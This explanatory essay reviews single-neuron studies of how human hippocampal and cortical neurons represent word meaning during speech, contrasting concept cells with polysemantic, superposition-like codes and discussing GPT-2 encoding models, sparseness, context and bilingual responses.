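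## Word meaning spread across many human neurons

People usually hear the word "God" in the middle of a sentence, but most concept-cell experiments showed patients one picture at a time. In *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (Yan and Hayden, May 2026), a team based mainly at Baylor College of Medicine reported that neurons in the hippocampus behave quite differently during ordinary speech, with individual neurons responding to many unrelated words. The researchers take the term "polysemantic" from work on artificial networks and suggest that the brain uses superposition too.

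### Predicting a neuron's response to a word

The team recorded 498 neurons in 15 patients with epilepsy. The patients listened to six stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*, 7,346 words in 47 minutes. That is too short to measure a neuron's response to each noun separately, since most nouns come up only a few times. The researchers therefore used an encoding model, which predicts a neuron's firing from a description of the word. They took GPT-2's vectors for the nouns and reduced each one to the 100 numbers, z₁ to z₁₀₀, that best capture the differences between them. In its basic form, the model is

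predicted firing = β₀ + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + β₁₀₀z₁₀₀

Each neuron has its own weights β. Yan and Hayden estimated them with ridge regression, which chooses weights that make the predictions accurate but adds a penalty, λ(β₁² + … + β₁₀₀²), to keep them small. The penalty stops the model from fitting random noise too closely. Researchers can then use the weights to predict a neuron's response to words the patient never heard, as Yan and Hayden did for a list of 50,000 nouns.

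The researchers could use the combined activity of many neurons to work out which word a patient was hearing, in many cases exactly. Nouns with similar GPT-2 vectors also evoked similar patterns of firing. This match improved as the researchers included more neurons, which suggests that each neuron carries a little information about many words.

Simulated concept cells failed the same test. Yan and Hayden gave them the sparseness that Waydo and colleagues had estimated, between 0.2% and 1%, and their patterns had almost no relation to meaning. This may be a result of how the simulation works. In Waydo and colleagues' calculation, a neuron responds to a fixed share of all things, whether or not those things are related, and cells that respond this way can't have similar patterns for God and Zeus. Real concept cells can have similar patterns for related things. De Falco and colleagues found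 that neurons respond to related things more often than to unrelated ones, and Reber and colleagues found similar patterns for pictures from the same category. The simulation therefore rules out concept cells whose responses don't depend on how things are related, unlike the ones neuroscientists have recorded.

### How many words activate one neuron

Lifetime sparseness measures how unevenly a neuron's firing is distributed over words. If r is the neuron's firing for a word and n is the number of words, the usual formula is

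S = [1 − (mean of r)² / (mean of r²)] / (1 − 1/n)

S is 0 if the neuron fires equally for every word and 1 if it fires for only one. The average in the hippocampus was 0.369, with a standard deviation of 0.305. Yan and Hayden also calculated a normalized entropy, which is 1 if the neuron fires equally for every word and 0 if it fires for only one. Its average was 0.910. On both measures, the real neurons were much less selective than the simulated concept cells.

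These invented neurons, tested on 1,000 words, show what such values can mean:

| Neuron | Lifetime sparseness | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Fires equally for all words | 0 | 1 |
| Fires equally for 630 words and is silent for the rest | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| Fires 10 times a second for 10 words and is silent for the rest | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Fires 10 times a second for 10 words and once a second for the rest | 0.40 | 0.98 |

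A neuron that responds to only 1% of words can score close to the observed averages if it also has a little background firing. The gap between real neurons and simulated concept cells depends on how much background firing the simulated cells have.

A third measure is how much information a neuron's firing carries about each word. It partly addresses this objection, because background noise carries no such information. Real neurons carried more information than the simulated concept cells, but that is a low standard, because a neuron that is on for only 1% of words and off for the rest can convey at most about 0.08 bits per word.

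The standard deviation of 0.305 is almost as large as the average sparseness, so the neurons must have differed greatly. Some of the 498 may have been very selective, which would fit Magyar and Collins's proposal that the hippocampus contains more than one group of neurons.

### Preferred words that have little in common

A neuron can respond to many words and still have a single meaning. Yan and Hayden's example is a Christmas neuron that responds to "Santa Claus", "reindeer" and "candy cane". To look for such themes, they sorted the neurons' tuning into 13 modules and measured how far apart in meaning each module's top words were. The top words were closer together than random words in one module, about as far apart as random words in eight, and farther apart in four.

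They then tested single neurons by taking each one's 10 to 100 preferred nouns. These also tended to be more scattered than random nouns, a pattern they call overdispersion. This is a stronger claim than polysemanticity, because a neuron whose meanings were assigned at random would have preferred nouns only as scattered as random ones. Overdispersion requires similar nouns to share a neuron less often than they would by chance. In the toy model of superposition, sharing does the least harm among features that rarely occur together, which may explain the pattern. For example, a neuron that covers both God and carburetors would seldom have to represent both at once.

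Yan and Hayden's maps of single neurons suggest how similar words could evoke similar patterns even though each neuron's preferred words are so far apart in meaning. The maps show several "modes", or local clusters of words with strong predicted responses, spaced fairly evenly across the range of meanings. Suppose a neuron's top 20 nouns form five clusters of four, with religious words in one and car parts in another. Only 30 of the 190 possible pairs are within a cluster. If those pairs have an average distance of 0.3, and random nouns have an average distance of 0.8, then the other 160 pairs need an average above 0.89 for the whole set to be more scattered than chance. That is possible, but only if the clusters are very far apart.

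The maps are also predictions, and errors in the weights could produce some of the scatter. Each neuron's weights define one direction in the space of GPT-2 vectors. An accurately measured God neuron's direction would point toward religious words, but if the weights were mostly noise, the direction would be arbitrary and the nouns farthest along it could come from several unrelated areas. Yan and Hayden got the same results with a method that sets many weights to exactly zero, so ridge regression isn't the cause. A comparison with random directions, like the one Bolukbasi and colleagues made for BERT, would better test how much noise contributes.

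### When the story changes

Yan and Hayden fitted separate weights to each story and found that, in all 15 patients, a neuron's weights differed more between two stories than between two halves of the same story. The weights didn't differ more between stories that were farther apart in time, so gradual drift in the recordings is an unlikely cause.

A simpler explanation, however, is that the stories contain different words. Suppose a neuron responds only to "God". A regression fitted to a story about a church would give the neuron large weights on the numbers that describe religious words, but one fitted to a baseball story that never mentions God would have no basis for doing so. The neuron would appear to have changed its tuning even though its response to "God" stayed the same. Two halves of one story share much of their vocabulary, so they wouldn't differ in this way.

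Comparing the same nouns across different stories avoids this problem. For each pair of stories, Yan and Hayden measured the distances between the population's responses to the shared nouns, then correlated the distances in one story with those in the other. The average correlation was 0.206, compared with about zero for mismatched words. They conclude that the arrangement of meanings is preserved while the responses of single neurons change. The correlation is clearly above chance, but distances in one story account for only about 4% of the variation in the other. Noise in the recordings would lower the correlation, so the true agreement may be stronger.

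They also compared three models of how the preceding words affect a neuron's firing. In the first, only the word itself matters. In the second, context raises or lowers the firing by the same amount for every word. In the third, context can change which words the neuron responds to most. The third model predicted firing best at nearly every context length, and about a quarter of the neurons showed a meaningful response only under that model.

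*A vectorial code for semantics in human hippocampus* (Franch, Mickiewicz and colleagues, 2025), also from Baylor, supports this with recordings of hundreds of neurons during stories. Distances between firing patterns followed distances in meaning when the word vectors came from a model that takes context into account, such as BERT. The relation was reversed with Word2Vec, an older method that gives a word the same vector in every context. Words with several senses evoked a wider range of responses, and Oxford Talks' *The neural code for semantics during language comprehension* gives "bank" as an example. Responses to "god" should therefore vary more than responses to "Godzilla", which nearly always means the monster.

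Franch and colleagues found an exception among words with very similar meanings. The closer these words were in meaning, the farther apart their patterns were. They suggest that this keeps near-synonyms from being confused. If so, "God" and "the Lord" could have less similar patterns than one would expect from their meanings.

Katlowitz, Belanger and colleagues (2025), in *Attention is all you need (in the brain)*, propose a formula for the effect of context. The response to a word is a weighted sum of its own vector and those of nearby words:

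response to "god" ≈ a₀ × v(god) + a₁ × v(guitar) + …

In "guitar god", the pattern for "god" would move toward the pattern for "guitar". Katlowitz and colleagues found that the weights on the context words correlate with a language model's attention weights, which determine how much information each earlier word contributes.

A review of this preprint in *Open reviews* (2026) generally accepts the results but raises the possibility that they could come from temporal autocorrelation, the tendency of things close in time to be alike. A story about a church will contain many religious words in a row, so the firing at one word will be related to the vectors of its neighbors even if neurons don't combine them. In fact, Katlowitz and colleagues found that responses were related to upcoming words as well as past ones. The review recommends fitting the model to some stretches of a story and testing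 it on others, and shifting the neural data in time to see how strong a relation arises by chance. The link with attention weights is harder to explain by autocorrelation.

### Mixed selectivity and superposition

A neuron has mixed selectivity if its firing depends on several variables, such as the word and the situation. The effects of these variables may add up, as in Yan and Hayden's second model, or the effect of one may depend on the other, as in their third, which is called nonlinear mixed selectivity. Rigotti and colleagues argued in 2013, based on recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys, that nonlinear mixed selectivity lets the brain solve problems it otherwise couldn't.

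Suppose a patient hears either "Zeus" (w = 1) or "Godzilla" (w = −1). Under one rule (c = 1), the patient presses the left button for gods and the right one for monsters. Under another (c = −1), the buttons are reversed.

| Word | Rule | w + c | w × c | Correct button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeus | Left for gods | 2 | 1 | Left |
| Godzilla | Left for gods | 0 | −1 | Right |
| Zeus | Left for monsters | 0 | −1 | Right |
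| Godzilla | Left for monsters | −2 | 1 | Left |

A cell that adds up its inputs and fires above some threshold can't pick the correct button from w and c, however they are weighted, because "left" is correct at both ends of the scale. The task becomes easy if one neuron responds to w × c.

Superposition also produces neurons that are hard to label, but it does so by fitting many features into fewer neurons, which works only if few features are present at once. Nonlinear mixed selectivity spreads a few variables over more dimensions than they need (three instead of two in this example), and all the variables can be present all the time.

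The success of Yan and Hayden's third model is evidence for nonlinear mixed selectivity. Their case for superposition is weaker, because it isn't clear that the brain is short of neurons. By Waydo and colleagues' figures, the medial temporal lobes have over 30,000 neurons for every object an adult recognizes. A defender of superposition could reply that the hippocampus also has to store places, events and many combinations of things, and that the brain needs backup neurons because individual neurons are noisy.

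### Categories, sounds and grammar in the cortex

Neurons in the cortex seem somewhat more selective. Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, recorded 287 neurons in the left prefrontal cortex of 13 patients who were awake during brain surgery. The patients heard an average of 131 sentences each. The researchers sorted the words into nine categories, including food, animals, names and actions, and found that 48 neurons distinguished at least one category from the rest. In the recordings with one type of electrode, 16 of the 19 selective neurons responded to a single category.

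The neurons had only mild preferences for particular categories, so they were not clearly monosemantic. On a scale from 0 (the same response to every category) to 1 (a response to only one), the 19 neurons averaged 0.32. A category is also much broader than a concept, so a neuron that prefers names could respond to both God and Godzilla just because both are names.

Jamali and colleagues also tested words that sound alike. Across 115 neurons, firing differed more between words such as "sun" and "son" than between words such as "son" and "dad", which sound different but belong to the same category. The firing therefore depended on something other than sound. The experiment used whole words, so it is unknown whether this extends to the first syllable of "Godzilla".

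Sentence context mattered here too. When patients heard the same words in random order, average selectivity fell from 0.34 to 0.19 in the nine neurons available for this comparison. Within sentences, a computer program could identify a word's category from the neurons' activity 26% of the time for the most predictable words but only 10% for the least predictable. Guessing would be right 11% of the time. The activity may therefore partly reflect what the listener expects to hear next, and an unexpected word would be hard to detect from it even if the listener understood the word.

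In a June 2026 *Nature* study of speaking rather than listening, Jing Cai and colleagues recorded 579 neurons in the frontal and temporal lobes of eight patients. Signals about a word appeared up to a second before the patient said it, according to Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Find Individual Neurons That Capture the Building Blocks of Human Speech* (2026). *Neuroscience breakthrough uses AI to uncover the cellular building blocks* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the patients produced 10,460 words in unscripted conversation. It also reports that about 9% of the neurons fired preferentially for certain parts of speech, 16% tracked how deeply a word was embedded in the sentence's structure, and 10% tracked its grammatical relation to other words. The neurons' firing also reflected up to five preceding words.

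Only about 2% of the neurons carried information about both grammar and meaning. This may not be evidence against mixed selectivity, because the overlap may be no smaller than chance would produce. If 16% of neurons followed grammar and 12% independently followed meaning, about 2% would follow both. Results about speaking also may not apply to listening. *Mirror manifolds*, a study of conversations, found that the hippocampus has only partly overlapping codes for spoken and heard words.

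### "God" and "Dios" in the same brain

A concept cell for God should respond to "Dios" in someone who speaks Spanish. *The tower that never fell* (Yan, 2026) describes a study in *Cell* that tested responses to translations in four patients who had spoken English and Spanish since early childhood. The researchers recorded hundreds of hippocampal neurons while the patients listened to about two hours of stories and podcasts in each language, read phrases aloud and held conversations.

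A few percent of neurons responded similarly to a word and its translation, such as "friends" and "amigos". Most responded quite differently in the two languages. Yet the distances between words' activity patterns matched across languages, so if two English words evoked similar patterns across all the neurons, their Spanish translations did too.

Yan explains this as a rotation. The example below has two invented neurons, and negative numbers mean firing below the usual rate. The Spanish patterns are the English ones turned by 90 degrees:

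| Meaning | English: neuron A, neuron B | Spanish: neuron A, neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| God | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Angel | 0.8, 0.6 | −0.6, 0.8 |
| Guitar | −1, 0 | 0, −1 |

The distance from God to angel is 0.63 in both languages, and from God to guitar it is 2. But neuron A responds to "God" and not to "Dios", while neuron B does the opposite. Anyone who looked only at neuron A would think it followed the English word. According to Yan, the rotation could let the two languages share one arrangement of meanings without interfering.

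The rarity of translation neurons isn't strong evidence against concept cells, which are also rare. Noise may explain part of the mismatch in the other neurons, because a poorly measured neuron can seem to change its preferences even within one language. Yan cautions that four people and two related languages are a small sample.

### Can both sets of findings be right?

Yan and Hayden propose a continuum, on which separate pictures of familiar things favor dedicated neurons and rapid speech favors polysemantic ones, and they don't think their results refute concept cells. Gerken and colleagues (2025) found some evidence for this when they recorded 2,286 neurons in and around the hippocampus while 29 patients watched an 83-minute film. Few neurons responded in the classic selective way, but the researchers could tell from the neurons' combined activity which characters were on screen. Since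 a film is made of pictures, the important difference may be between isolated and continuous material rather than between pictures and words.

Other experiments fit the proposal less well. In *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons*, Dijksterhuis and colleagues describe neurons that responded selectively while patients read connected text. Rey and colleagues found that neurons responded consistently to the same person in pictures and in stories, and that fewer than 1% of the neurons that did not respond initially came to respond to a person in one particular story. Jamali and colleagues found that prefrontal neurons were less selective when words were presented outside their sentences, whereas the proposed continuum would predict that they would be more selective.

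The choice of material probably explains more. Concept-cell researchers usually find out what a neuron responds to and then test it with those things. The Baylor patients all heard the same stories, regardless of what their neurons responded to. If the stories mention 500 different things, an almost silent neuron in Magyar and Collins's model has about a 61% chance of responding to none of them. An encoding model would still assign that neuron 100 weights, which would describe small fluctuations around its background firing rate.

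Those fluctuations may be meaningful. In Reber and colleagues' recordings, neurons that met no criterion for a response still carried information about categories. The two camps could therefore be describing the same neurons, with one reporting their few large responses and the other their many small ones.

The two methods may also sample different neurons or different processes. In a separate preprint, Katlowitz (2025) reports that hippocampal neurons continue to process word meaning under general anesthesia. That activity can't depend on the patient thinking about God, so a neuron that fires whenever the patient thinks about God may be involved in a different process.

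The speed of speech is another problem. Patients heard 7,346 words in 47 minutes, or about one every 0.38 seconds. In the original concept-cell experiments, researchers counted spikes from 0.3 to 1 second after a picture appeared. A concept cell with the same timing would respond to "God" while the patient was hearing the next two words. Unless the analysis allowed for this delay, it would attribute some of those spikes to the words after "God", and the neuron would seem more polysemantic and sensitive to context than it is.

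Defenders of concept cells can also question how Yan and Hayden measure relatedness. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, argue that the neocortex organizes knowledge into categories, while the hippocampus links things a person has experienced together. One hippocampal neuron responded to airplanes and to Leslie Nielsen, who starred in *Airplane!* Another responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both appeared in *Rocky* films, but not to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky. A patient who loved *Airplane!* would associate airplanes with Nielsen, even if a language model represented them as far apart.

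The best reply to this is that personal associations should make a neuron's preferred words more closely related than chance, but Yan and Hayden found them less closely related. Going by De Falco and colleagues' percentages, most of what activates a concept cell could also be unrelated. The two sides use different terms, but they disagree mainly about how many things activate a neuron and whether the same things activate it from one story to the next.

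Recording the same neurons in both ways would help. Researchers could use pictures to find the concept a neuron responds to, then play stories that mention it dozens of times in different contexts. The stories should also include the unrelated nouns that the encoding model predicts will activate the neuron, so that researchers can measure its responses to them directly.

### Hearing "God" and then "Godzilla"

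The two views make different predictions for a listener who hears the test words in a series of stories:

| The listener hears | If concept cells carry the meaning | If a polysemantic population carries it |
|---|---|---|
| "God" in a psalm | A small share of neurons fires strongly, and also does so for "the Almighty" | Many neurons change their firing, in a pattern similar to the one for "Jesus" |
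| "God" in a story about a family | The same neurons fire | Many neurons respond differently, but the pattern is still close to "Jesus" |
| "Guitar god" | The God neurons fire only if the phrase makes the listener think of God | The pattern for "god" moves toward music |
| "Godzilla" | Mostly different neurons fire, and a picture of the monster also activates them | Some of the same neurons fire, in a pattern closer to "monster" than to "God" |
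| "Dios", for a bilingual listener | The God neurons fire | Individual neurons respond differently, but the distances to other Spanish words match the English ones |

Both views allow for a neuron that responds to "God" and "Godzilla", so finding one would do little to show which view is right. Testing a neuron that responds to "God" on many related and unrelated words would be more useful. If De Falco and colleagues are right, it should respond to "Jesus" and "angel" more often than to "Godzilla" or "carburetor". If overdispersion is real, the words that trigger its strongest responses should be farther apart in meaning than randomly chosen words, even when researchers measure those responses directly.

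A listener who has heard only the first syllable of "Godzilla" can't yet rule out "God". The token "God" is similarly ambiguous for a language model. But the listener hears "zilla" within a fraction of a second, perhaps before neurons in the hippocampus have begun to respond. A God neuron might then not fire at all, or fire only briefly. A brief response would mean that the listener had momentarily considered "God", but a researcher who averaged the neuron's activity over the whole word could mistake it for a response to the monster.
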